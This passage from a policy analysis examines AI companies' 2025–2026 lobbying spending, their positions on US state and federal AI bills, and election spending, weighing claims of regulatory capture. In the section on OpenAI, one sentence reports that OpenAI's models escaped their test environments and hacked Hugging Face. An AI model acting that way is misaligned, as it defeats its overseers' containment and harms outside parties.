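The reports also omit most attempts to persuade the public. In an example from the Clerk of the House, a company pays one firm to help plan a campaign and another to place advertisements urging citizens to contact their representatives. The company must report the cost of the plan but not of the advertising space. Nearly all AI risk talk is likewise unreported. Executives' essays, interviews and speeches to the United Nations may cost a company money and may influence legislators, but they are not lobbying contacts.

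The disclosures also have narrower gaps. The Act covers federal lobbying, so lobbying in state capitals and Brussels is mostly absent. Consultants who give advice without contacting officials may not have to register. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* describes a defence company, TurbineOne, that works with the lobbying firm Forbes Tate on how to talk about AI. Forbes Tate is not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so nobody discloses what TurbineOne pays it.

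### What the companies spent in 2026

The table gives spending in millions of dollars. The second-quarter figures come from CNBC, as cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Most of the first-quarter figures come from Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026).

| Company | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 | First half of 2026 |
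|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | 5.99 | 13.1 |
| Amazon | 4.4 | 4.36 | 8.8 |
| Google | 2.9 | 3.57 | 6.5 |
| Microsoft | about 2.4 | 2.69 | about 5.1 |
| Anthropic | 1.56 | 1.97 | 3.53 |
| Nvidia | about 1.2 | 1.25 | about 2.5 |
| OpenAI | 1.02 | 1.20 | 2.22 |

Two of the first-quarter figures are estimates. Microsoft's is calculated from the 13% rise that The Next Web reported for the second quarter. Nvidia's is based on Axios' report that its spending held steady from 2025, when it disclosed $4.95 million for the year. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times article, gives matching half-year totals for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta again spent the most of the Big Tech companies in the third quarter, at $5.9 million.

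In the first half of the year, Meta, whose chief executive has long played down the dangers of AI, spent almost four times as much on lobbying as Anthropic. The filings don't separate AI spending from the rest, so this gap doesn't show how much more Meta spent on AI. Meta's lobbyists also worked on children's safety, privacy and encryption, as they would have done without large language models. Amazon spent at least $4 million in the last quarter of 2025, part of it on data centres, the electricity grid and energy production, according to Spotlight PA (2026). Large companies also have more businesses for Congress to regulate.

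Anthropic spent over 50% more on lobbying in the second quarter than Nvidia, one of the most valuable companies in the world. It also spent nearly half as much as Lockheed Martin, the largest lobbying spender among US defence contractors. This is heavy spending for a company of Anthropic's age. It is consistent with the capture version, but a company that sincerely feared its own technology and wanted laws about it would also spend heavily.

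### How the laboratories' spending grew

Neither laboratory had a federal lobbyist in 2022. The next table follows them from their first year, again in millions of dollars.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| 2024 | 1.8 to 2.0 | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| January to March 2025 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| All of 2025 | 2.99 | 3.1 |
| First half of 2026 | 2.22 | 3.53 |

The 2024 figures are estimates calculated from percentage increases. Food & Water Watch's *AI Giants Anthropic and Open AI Supercharged Lobbying Spending Under Trump* (2026) compared the five quarters after President Trump took office with the five before, and found that Anthropic's spending rose by 494% and OpenAI's by 98.5%. Anthropic spent about $4.7 million in the later period, and dividing by 5.94 gives roughly $0.8 million for the earlier one. The same calculation gives about $2.0 million for OpenAI. The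 2024 estimates are given as ranges because the earlier period includes the last three months of 2023.

Anthropic first spent $1 million on lobbying in a single quarter in the summer of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). It spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). OpenSecrets, which tracks money in US politics, counted three OpenAI lobbyists in 2023 and 18 in 2024.

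Some of the growth in Anthropic's lobbying spending clearly came from disputes with the government that had nothing to do with catastrophic risk. Early in 2026 the company was fighting the Pentagon over acceptable military uses of its models, and its lobbyists listed that subject in their report. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, which had to take models offline and negotiate. Any company in that position would hire lobbyists. But Anthropic's quarterly spending had already almost tripled between the start and summer of 2025, so these disputes explain only the later part of the rise.

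The better reason to discount the growth is that companies on every side of the argument are spending more. Nvidia, whose chief executive dismisses talk of catastrophe, increased its reported lobbying about sevenfold between 2024 and 2025. If both companies that warn of catastrophe and companies that dismiss it spend more as Congress takes up AI, then rising spending is about equally likely whether or not the warnings are a lobbying tactic. The growth is therefore very weak evidence for or against the capture version of the claim.

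### Fees that trackers count twice

In October 2026 the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, published a total that does not fit the company figures. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* put the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 23% more than in the second. This implies a second-quarter total of

$7.5 million ÷ 1.23 ≈ $6.1 million

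whereas the companies' figures for that quarter come to

$1.97 million + $1.20 million + $1.25 million = $4.42 million.

Rounding cannot explain a difference of $1.7 million. Even if POGO rounded both of its numbers in the direction that would most narrow the gap, its implied total would still be above $6 million.

The lower total is safer to use. *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), an analysis by Issue One, a group that campaigns on money in politics, gives the same three second-quarter figures. Anthropic's first-quarter report also fits, since its $1.56 million plus the second quarter's $1.97 million equals the $3.53 million reported for the half-year.

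Double counting is the most likely reason for the higher total. A search of the disclosure database for a company's name returns its own reports and those of every firm it hires, and it is easy to add them all up. Other trackers seem to have done this. Legis1, a service that follows Congress, added $3.92 million in-house to $1.02 million for outside firms to get $4.94 million for Anthropic's lobbying since 2023. Some of the outside spending does belong in the total, because Anthropic hired its first firm a year before it began filing its own reports in March 2024, but most of the $1.02 million was probably already included in the $3.92 million.

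Published figures also differ for a single quarter. Anthropic's own report for the third quarter of 2025 listed $1,010,000 in lobbying spending, according to Legis1. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* put the figure at $1.18 million. The $170,000 difference is about what three outside firms might charge.

It is less certain that such fees explain all of POGO's gap. Aquia Group, which has lobbied for Anthropic since 2023, reported $240,000 over four filings (Congress.wiki's *Anthropic, PBC*), or about $60,000 each. At that rate, the three companies would have needed about 28 contracts in total to reach $1.7 million in one quarter. That number is high but possible, since Anthropic had been adding firms since late 2025, including Fierce Government Relations, and Nvidia and OpenAI also hire outside lobbyists. Some contracts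 may cost much more than Aquia's, or amended filings may account for part of the difference.

If POGO's third-quarter figure is too high by the same proportion, the three companies spent about $5.4 million. The 23% growth could still be right, because overstating both quarters by the same proportion wouldn't change the growth rate.

Issue One reports that Alphabet, Google's parent, spent $5.3 million on lobbying in the second quarter, while CNBC reports $3.57 million for Google. Issue One probably included Alphabet's other businesses, since the Act treats a subsidiary with its own lobbyists as a separate filer. The difference is unlikely to come from Issue One adding outside fees, because its figures for Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic match CNBC's. The larger number is the better measure of what the whole corporation spends.

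Trade associations create a smaller overlap. Issue One counted $41.8 million in lobbying spending by 11 technology companies and their main associations in the first half of 2026, up 10% from a year earlier. The companies' reports should already include the dues that pay for the associations' lobbying, so some money may be counted twice. But two of those associations, TechNet and NetChoice, together spent only $500,000 of the roughly $22 million counted in the second quarter, so any double counting from them hardly changes the total.

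### Risk-focused nonprofits, and a ratio

The nonprofits that lobby about catastrophic risk spend far less than the companies. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the group that published the extinction statement, spent about $310,000 on lobbying in 2025, less than Anthropic spent in any single quarter that year.

The Center for AI Policy, a now-closed group that worked only on catastrophic risks from advanced AI, spent $483,720 on lobbying from late 2023 to March 2025, all of it on its own staff (Legis1). Anthropic spent about that much every three weeks in the spring of 2026. Legis1 lists two reports of $110,000 each for the second quarter of 2026 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, which is linked to the grantmaker. Both reports name the same four lobbyists, so the same spending may have been reported twice.

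The largest gap in the available data is between these groups and the technology industry as a whole. Eleven Big Tech companies spent more than $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to Sludge (2026), about 340 times the Action Fund's $310,000.

That ratio is arithmetically correct but not very informative, because the $105 million paid for lobbying on every subject, including tax and trade. If a quarter of that money went to lobbying on AI, the ratio would drop to about 85 to 1. Filers don't report spending by issue, so nobody can say whether a quarter is too high or too low.

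The $310,000 covers only the Action Fund. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours AI safeguards, also lobbies Congress, as do the youth-led group Encode, the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI, which campaigns on extinction risk. If all the risk-focused groups together spent ten times as much as the Action Fund, and a quarter of the companies' lobbying money concerned AI, the companies would outspend the groups on AI by about 8.5 to 1. Charities may also report under tax-law definitions that include state lobbying and appeals to the public, so a nonprofit's total can cover activities that a company's leaves out. This would make the real gap somewhat wider.

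The comparison also treats the two sums as spending on opposite sides, though Issue One's industry total includes Anthropic, which has backed state safety laws. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but POGO's article notes that some companies favour more oversight. If the regulatory capture version of the claim is right, Anthropic's lobbyists and the nonprofits are working for the same outcome, and part of the ratio compares spending on the same side.

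These objections leave only a modest conclusion, that under any plausible assumption the companies spend several times as much on lobbying about AI as the risk-focused nonprofits do. If regulatory capture is under way in Washington, the companies' own lobbyists are doing most of the paid lobbying for it.

### Counting everyone who lobbies on AI

Arguments about industry influence often cite how much lobbying firms earn from AI-related work. Bloomberg Government found that they earned almost $130 million in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the last quarter, and nearly $300 million since the start of 2023, just after ChatGPT's release.

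This total overstates spending on AI lobbying in one respect, because the analysts counted the whole fee for any report that mentioned AI or one of several dozen related terms, such as "robotics", "smart glasses" and "GPU" (the type of chip used to train models), even if the report also covered other subjects. It also omits the reports that organisations file on their own behalf, so the salaries of Meta's or Anthropic's in-house lobbyists are missing. Adding the $130 million to the companies' totals would count some fees twice, since those totals already include what the companies paid outside firms.

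The number of lobbyists working on AI is easier to measure than the amount spent. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, found that 3,570 of 13,699 registered lobbyists, or 26%, worked on AI at least once in 2025, up from 1,332, or 11%, in 2022. Many lobbyists have several clients, so the report also counted lobbyist-client pairs, which rose from 1,672 to 6,110 over the same period.

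The count includes any lobbyist who mentioned AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles in even one report during the year, and gives them the same weight as one who worked on nothing else. It also misses people who wrote only "energy infrastructure" when they meant data centres. The trend is more reliable than the totals. The number of AI lobbyists was flat from 2020 to 2022 and then rose by two-thirds in 2023, the year of the extinction statement. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, would probably have drawn lobbyists to the subject even without talk of extinction, so the timing doesn't show that the warnings caused the rise.

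Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the pairings. Tanglis and O'Grady conclude that corporate lobbying has effectively throttled federal regulation, but their corporate category is much broader than the AI industry. The US Chamber of Commerce employed the most AI lobbyists, with 91. The category also includes hospitals, retailers and drug companies, and software companies made up less than a third of the corporate total.

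Some of these corporate clients want AI companies restrained. The Recording Industry Association of America, which opposes weaker copyright protection, paid outside lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025. The songwriters' society ASCAP spent more on outside lobbyists than Anthropic did, by Bloomberg Government's count, though Anthropic does most of its lobbying through its own staff. Copyright infringement is among the present harms in the distraction version of the claim, and rights holders still paid to lobby about it. But they are wealthy industries protecting their own income, and people harmed by a biased hiring system or a faulty benefits decision have no comparable trade association to pay for lobbyists.

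## Lobbying positions: what the companies asked lawmakers for

Anthropic's lobbyists worked on AI safety standards in the spring of 2026, according to Axios, but their filings do not show which side they took. Letters to legislators, testimony and public statements often do, which makes it possible to test the capture version of the claim. That version predicts that the companies that warn most about AI will ask for rules that cost their rivals more than themselves.

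The table gives positions on the main American measures since 2023 and on the EU's AI Act. "Preemption" means that a federal law overrides state laws.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for powerful AI models (US Senate hearing, May 2023) | Proposed them; in 2025 called government approval before release "disastrous" | Asked for a testing and auditing regime | Microsoft supported licences; Google preferred to rely on existing regulators |
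| EU AI Act (law since 2024) | Asked officials not to treat general-purpose models as high-risk; signed the voluntary code of practice in 2025 | Signed the code | Google and Microsoft also lobbied for lighter duties; Meta refused to sign the code |
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | Opposed it | Asked for weaker enforcement, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Google and Meta opposed it; Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported it |
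| SB 53 (California, signed 2025) | Opposed it at first; asked for a tougher version in August 2026 | Supported it before it passed | Meta called the signed law a positive step |
| RAISE Act (New York, signed 2025) | Welcomed the final, weaker law | Worried that an early version would hurt smaller companies; welcomed the final law | Industry opposition led legislators to drop mandatory audits |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws (defeated in the US Senate, 2025) | Had asked for preemption with voluntary federal rules | Opposed it | Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft supported it |
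| SB 3444 and SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | Testified for SB 3444, then disowned its liability shield; supported SB 315 | Opposed SB 3444; supported SB 315 | |
| Federal bills with preemption (2026) | Gave one draft qualified support; asked for mandatory national rules | Asked for mandatory testing and a federal power to block models | Google, Nvidia, Dell and Samsung lobbied for preemption |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Signed | Signed, but called it only "a start" | Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed |

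### OpenAI's changes of position

In May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement appeared, Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license AI systems above a certain capability level and be able to revoke licences. Licensing can keep newcomers out of a market, so critics who accuse OpenAI of regulatory capture cite this testimony more than any other. Altman also told the senators that the rules should not slow down start-ups or open-source projects.

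OpenAI asked for milder rules in Europe. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied to soften the EU's AI Act. Time also published a paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials the previous September. The draft law placed heavy duties on "high-risk" systems. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its general-purpose model at the time, was not high-risk in itself, even though customers could put it to high-risk uses. The text that the European Parliament approved that June gave such models a separate, shorter list of duties.

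OpenAI next opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed security requirements and legal liability on developers of the most expensive models. It argued in a letter to the legislature that the bill would hamper the industry's growth and American leadership (The Verge Today). In March 2025 the company asked the Trump administration to override state AI laws. Fortune (2025) reported that its proposed replacement was a voluntary framework that would set no rules and would give companies a single "front door" to the federal government. The states had 741 AI bills pending at the time and more than 781 by the end of the month. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) reports OpenAI's concern that such laws risked "bogging down innovation". That May, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a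 model's release would be "disastrous", although he had proposed roughly such a requirement two years earlier.

After Congress did not preempt state AI laws, OpenAI turned to the states. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called the new plan "reverse federalism". OpenAI would lobby one legislature after another for safety laws the industry could accept, until enough similar laws amounted to a national standard. Gizmodo described the campaign as an attempt to "work the refs".

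In Illinois, OpenAI first backed SB 3444, which would have freed AI developers from liability for killing or seriously injuring 100 or more people, or for property damage above $1 billion (Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). To qualify, a developer would only have had to publish a safety plan and not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said this set the bar "very low", because proving intent in a case involving AI would be very hard. A month later, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that "we do not support the liability safe harbor". She said the company had supported the bill for other reasons and had been silent on that provision (Miller (2026), in *It’s just a bill*). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed a stronger bill, SB 315, which requires outside auditors to check whether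 developers follow their own safety plans.

In August OpenAI went further and asked California to amend SB 53 to make developers monitor models during training and testing for attempts to get past another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI's own models had recently escaped their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, as Forkast reported. In September Lehane wrote that AI that speeds up AI development "demands more than voluntary commitments", as quoted in The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). The company also announced support for four more California bills, on safety assessments, standards for auditors, young users and biological threats (OpenAI).

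Until 2026, OpenAI's leaders warned of catastrophe while the company resisted or tried to soften the AI Act, SB 1047 and SB 53. This counts against the idea that it wanted strict regulation to crush its competitors. It also fits poorly with the idea that the company acted on its warnings. The later change has at least two plausible causes. The hacking incident may have alarmed OpenAI about its own models and made it want more monitoring. Or, after preemption failed, the company may have given up on escaping state laws and wanted a say in writing them.

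### Companies that asked lawmakers to wait

Some of the industry's most effective lobbying has played down AI's dangers. By 2024 IBM, Meta, Nvidia and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were telling Congress that AI was more a business opportunity than a threat to humanity, and that strict rules would give China the lead. In April 2024 Jay Obernolte, the Republican chair of the House task force on AI, said that licensing the most advanced models was "the wrong path".

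*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compares this kind of argument to what it calls the "Deny and Delay Playbook" of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, in which companies call for more evidence to postpone regulation. It cites a partner at Andreessen Horowitz who wanted no new AI rules until researchers understood how much risk AI adds to that of existing computer systems. It also points to an article calling for evidence-based AI policy, five of whose seventeen authors had ties to AI or technology companies that the article did not disclose. The paper argues that a lack of evidence is a good reason to make companies disclose more, and it does not treat everyone who asks for evidence as an industry ally.

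Kayser-Bril compared the executives who warn about AI to tobacco companies. Judging by actual bills, the comparison fits those executives' opponents better. Tobacco companies denied the danger of their products, which helped them avoid regulation. Executives who warn of extinction give legislators a reason to act, which makes more sense if they want a particular kind of regulation than if they want none.

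Companies that want less regulation have mainly asked for preemption, a federal override of state AI laws. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reported that a dozen congressional aides flew to Austin on an industry-funded trip and met executives and lobbyists from companies seeking preemption, including Google, Nvidia, Dell and Samsung. Many of the state bills that preemption could affect have nothing to do with catastrophe. In 2025, for example, Texas and California were both considering bills on discrimination by AI systems. A broad federal override would therefore remove rules on present harms as well, and companies that say little about extinction have lobbied for it.

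### How a company can gain from a rule that costs it money

The capture version depends on an economic argument that fits the AI industry's cost structure. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, a Brookings Institution working paper, Vipra and Korinek (2023) explain that training a leading model is very expensive, while serving one more customer is cheap. A company's average costs therefore fall as it grows, and the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, where one company or a few can supply everyone more cheaply than many could. They warn that established companies might use "strategic lobbying" to deter new ones.

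The cost of the lawyers, audits and reports that a safety law requires also barely grows with the number of customers. In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman coined the term "raising rivals' costs" for the strategy of profiting from a cost that falls harder on competitors.

Suppose a law costs every developer $20 million a year. For a large company with revenue of $10 billion, that is 0.2% of revenue. For each of twenty small developers with revenue of $50 million and a profit of $10 million, it is 40% of revenue and turns the profit into a $10 million loss, so all twenty close. Their customers had been spending a total of $1 billion a year.

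Now suppose 30% of that spending moves to the large company, which keeps half of any extra revenue as profit.

net gain = (30% × $1,000 million × 50%) − $20 million = $130 million

The large company pays the full cost and still gains much more than it spends. It would break even if it won 4% of the lost business. Its lobbyists could truthfully say they were supporting a law that would cost their employer $20 million a year.

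The result depends on conditions that do not always hold. The law has to apply to the small developers and cost them enough to drive them out or slow them down. Their customers have to see the large company's product as a substitute. If the small developers were the large company's customers, their closure would reduce its revenue.

### Whom the laws cover

The bills mostly fail the first condition. SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main duties, and the New York and Illinois laws also target the largest developers. In an opinion article for the Daily Herald, OpenAI described the Illinois law as applying to "OpenAI and the other largest developers".

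With a $500 million exemption, the twenty small companies in the example pay nothing and stay open. The large company gains no customers and loses $20 million. A competitor just above the threshold would pay 4% of its revenue, which would hurt it but probably not put it out of business.

These laws may also cost less than the example assumes. The law firm Akerman compares SB 315 to securities law because it requires developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and does not, on its face, let the state decide which models are good or bad. The audits add an expense, but any company with enough money to train a leading model can afford it.

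Advocates for small companies still object. The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* argued that, without a trusted standard for evaluating AI, the Illinois audits would produce inconsistent and even meaningless results, and that fifty different state systems would be hard to follow. Lehane made a similar argument for OpenAI in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), saying a patchwork of laws would drain resources "especially at start-ups and small companies". The patchwork objection is weak against laws with size exemptions, since a company that is exempt in every state has nothing to comply with, however many states pass them. It has more force against ordinary state AI laws that apply to companies of any size.

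### How an exemption could stop protecting rivals

Critics can reply that legislators may lower a threshold once a law exists. If the threshold in the example fell to $40 million, all twenty small developers would again face the full cost and the large company would again gain $130 million. There is some evidence that this could happen. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when he thought smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. SB 53 also requires a state agency to review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes.

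A threshold can cover more companies over time without being amended. One based on the amount of computing used in training covers more developers as computing gets cheaper, and one based on revenue covers them as they grow. Amodei wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months. At that rate, a new company with $100 million in revenue would pass $500 million in under eight months. Fast growth would therefore shorten its exemption, but losing the exemption would also do less harm, because by then the company could afford the $20 million.

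Open models are a more serious problem for the defence. A developer that keeps its model closed and runs it on its own computers can watch for misuse, correct faults or withdraw the model, but a developer that releases an open model gives up all of these abilities. A law that required continuous monitoring or recall would therefore be an expense for Anthropic but close to a ban for a competitor that gives its models away. The competitor's size would make little difference, because the difficulty comes from releasing models openly. Vipra and Korinek say that open models limit the power of the leading companies but also bring growing safety risks and more opportunities for malicious use.

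Existing state laws mainly require published plans, incident reports and audits, which developers of open models can also provide. OpenAI's proposed amendment to SB 53 concerns models in training or evaluation, which no one has downloaded yet. The evidence for the regulatory capture version of the claim would be much stronger if a legislature adopted duties that continue after release and that only developers of closed models can meet.

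### Weak laws as protection against strong ones

A company can also support regulation to prevent something worse. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a strict law that would cost it $500 million. Its expected cost is $150 million. If it helps to pass a weak law costing $20 million, and legislators then feel less pressure to act, the chance of the strict law might fall to 10%. Its expected cost would be

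$20 million + (10% × $500 million) = $70 million

so supporting the weak law saves it $80 million. No competitor has to suffer, which makes this strategy immune to everything in the previous sections about exemptions.

An early version of New York's RAISE Act required outside audits, which legislators removed after the industry objected, according to Miller. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul then pressed legislators to weaken the reporting requirements and reduce the penalties, bringing the law closer to California's. Leading the Future, a political committee funded by AI investors and executives, supports the weakened law and opposes Alex Bores, the legislator who had pushed for a stronger one.

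SB 315 is evidence in the other direction, at least for OpenAI and Anthropic. It restored the audits that New York had dropped. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, usually a critic of OpenAI, told Politico he was pleasantly surprised by OpenAI's endorsement. If OpenAI had wanted the weakest law available, it could have kept asking Illinois to copy California. Fortune (2026) observed that OpenAI's request to toughen SB 53 broke with the usual assumption that companies want fewer rules.

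There are two reasons not to make too much of this. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* noted that a well-resourced laboratory already does everything on OpenAI's list, so the company was asking the law to require what it already did. A strong state law also places little burden on a company if Congress later overrides it. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would override state laws for three years. In the same article, Lehane called the draft "a productive step forward", warned states against "policy creep" and said they should not be asked to manage significant national security risks.

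Few of the parties now oppose preemption in principle. Brad Carson runs Public First Action, a group that has fought attempts to override state laws and has received $20 million from Anthropic, but he told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Washington adopted a comprehensive approach. The parties disagree about how much federal regulation there should be in exchange for giving up state laws. A company's support for a "national standard" is therefore little guide to its position until the standard has been drafted.

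The White House accord is one page long. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that it calls for four levels of checks from the signatories, including reviews by outsiders and supervision by independent boards, and that President Trump called it "morally binding". It also mentions possible future laws in vague terms. OpenAI signed it less than three weeks after arguing that voluntary commitments were not enough. David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture a year earlier, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". A voluntary promise does not put competitors out of business, so the accord is poor evidence of an attempt to raise rivals' costs. It could well help delay a binding law, which would benefit signatories that dismiss talk of catastrophe, such as Nvidia, as much as those that engage in it.

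### Anthropic as the hardest case

If the capture version is true of any company, it should be true of Anthropic. Its leaders warn the most about AI risk, and since 2024 it has fairly consistently supported more regulation than its competitors have.

Amodei would prefer one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws, but says that AI is moving too fast to wait for Congress. Anthropic opposed the ten-year ban on state laws because it "would have blocked any action without offering a federal alternative", and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic also argued that competition might lead laboratories to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes, and that a law would stop them from gaining an advantage by doing so. A company that feared the technology but felt compelled to keep building it would want such a law, because it would fall behind its competitors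 if it alone were careful.

A selfish company in Anthropic's position would also have wanted SB 53. Anthropic had already published a safety framework before the law required one, so complying cost it little extra. Any expense fell on competitors that had done less. Such a law also helps a company that sells itself partly on safety, because corporate customers can see that legislators take the subject seriously. On this account, Anthropic does not need to harm start-ups and loses nothing by supporting an exemption for them. It may even benefit, because many of those start-ups buy its models.

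This version is less persuasive for the laws passed so far because the amounts involved are small. OpenAI and Google had also published safety frameworks, so their extra costs were also low. Even if SB 53 had cost each of them $20 million more than it cost Anthropic, they would hardly have noticed. Anthropic would have accepted years of political conflict, including accusations from the White House, for a very small competitive advantage. The benefit to its reputation could be larger, but nobody has measured it.

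Anthropic's position on SB 1047 doesn't fit either account well. It first asked legislators to let the state act only after harm had occurred. After they amended the bill, it told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, but that it was not certain. A company seeking to burden its competitors would not have asked for weaker enforcement. But a company that considered catastrophe a serious possibility might have wanted enforcement before the harm, since afterwards would be too late. Anthropic argued that rigid rules might require the wrong precautions because nobody yet knew which ones worked, which is reasonable but would also suit a company that wanted looser rules for itself.

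The Illinois bills provide better evidence because they divided the companies. SB 3444 would have protected both Anthropic and OpenAI from liability. Anthropic opposed it anyway, and its head of state government relations, Cesar Fernandez, told Munis that legislation should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Giving up legal protection is riskier for a company that thinks its products could cause a catastrophe than for one that thinks they could not, so the position is more likely if Anthropic believes its own warnings.

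Still, the bill that Anthropic preferred would have hurt its main competitor, OpenAI, more. SB 3261, an earlier form of SB 315, would have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress, and OpenAI has a far larger consumer audience. Opposing OpenAI's favoured bill also let Anthropic appear more responsible at OpenAI's expense. These advantages do not cancel the liability that Anthropic agreed to bear itself.

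Amodei's 2026 proposals matter more to both accounts than disclosure laws do, because mandatory testing, with a government power to stop a release, could delay a product worth billions and so cost a company far more. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a similar bill that would require developers to design models to prevent catastrophic risks and let them challenge a blocked release in court (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The Reuters report that Stan summarised named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies whose models the bill would cover. A rule confined to those three would burden Anthropic and spare less advanced developers. Anthropic knew what government intervention could cost, because export controls had forced it to take models offline in June 2026, the same month Amodei made his proposals.

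Such a rule could later protect the same three companies. A competitor that caught up would have to pass the tests before selling its first leading model, while Google, Anthropic and OpenAI went on selling models that had already passed. How much this protected them would depend on how long the tests took and who ran them. The charge of regulatory capture would be strong if the testers relied on the leading laboratories for staff and methods, but weak if independent government experts tested every company quickly and by the same standard. The Senate negotiators were still arguing over who should run the tests and had not published a text.

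## Election spending in 2026: money for and against AI regulation

By September 2026, AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to political committees and advocacy groups ahead of that November's midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Election filings are better evidence of what donors want than lobbying reports are, because a committee that pays for election advertisements has to name the candidate it supports or opposes.

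### How the money moves

Most of the spending on candidates came from super PACs, which are US political committees that may raise unlimited sums from people, companies and unions to spend on elections. A super PAC may not coordinate with a candidate's campaign, so its spending is mostly independent expenditures, such as advertisements it plans and buys itself. It must report its donors and payments to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

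A 501(c)(4) group is an advocacy nonprofit named after a section of the tax code. It may do some political work and does not have to name its donors publicly. If someone gives $1 million to such a group and the group passes it to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the group as its donor, so the public never learns who supplied the money. Critics call money given this way "dark money".

Super PACs also give to each other. If one raises $20 million and gives all of it to another, both report receiving $20 million, and adding their receipts gives $40 million. Announced totals can be higher still, because they may include pledges, money held by nonprofits, and money for state elections, most of which FEC filings don't cover. The table lists announcements, receipts and spending separately.

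| Group | Announced | Received | Spent on races for Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future and affiliates | Over $140 million by April 2026 | $80.8 million in federal filings | $37.6 million |
| Public First and affiliates | Over $80 million by June 2026, before another $20 million from Anthropic | About $29 million in federal filings | $23.3 million by 22 October |
| Meta's committees | $65 million | $40 million after refunds | None; they work on state races |
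| Innovation Council Action | About $100 million in pledges | Not public | Not known |

### Leading the Future

The super PAC Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, supports candidates who want light regulation and a single national AI law that would override state laws. It mostly funds other committees. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) found that it had paid out about $52 million by early November, including $20 million to Think Big, which targets Democratic voters, and $20 million to American Mission, which targets Republicans. A fourth super PAC, Building the Future, appeared in October to help candidates who favour data centres.

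Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker built on FEC filings, lists the donors. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $12.5 million in August 2025 and again in February 2026. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife, Anna, each gave $12.5 million in September 2025. These four people supplied $75 million, or 93%, of the $80.8 million the tracker showed in early December 2026.

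OpenAI does not appear as a donor. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* noted that the Brockmans give in a "personal capacity", which lets OpenAI say it is staying out of the midterms. Citation Needed can obscure this distinction because it also totals gifts by the donor's employer, and so shows an AI company giving $25 million. The Brockmans made these gifts while OpenAI was still asking for a federal override of state laws, a year before the company called for mandatory national rules. The gifts therefore conflict less with OpenAI's present position than they seem to, though the network went on spending the money through 2026.

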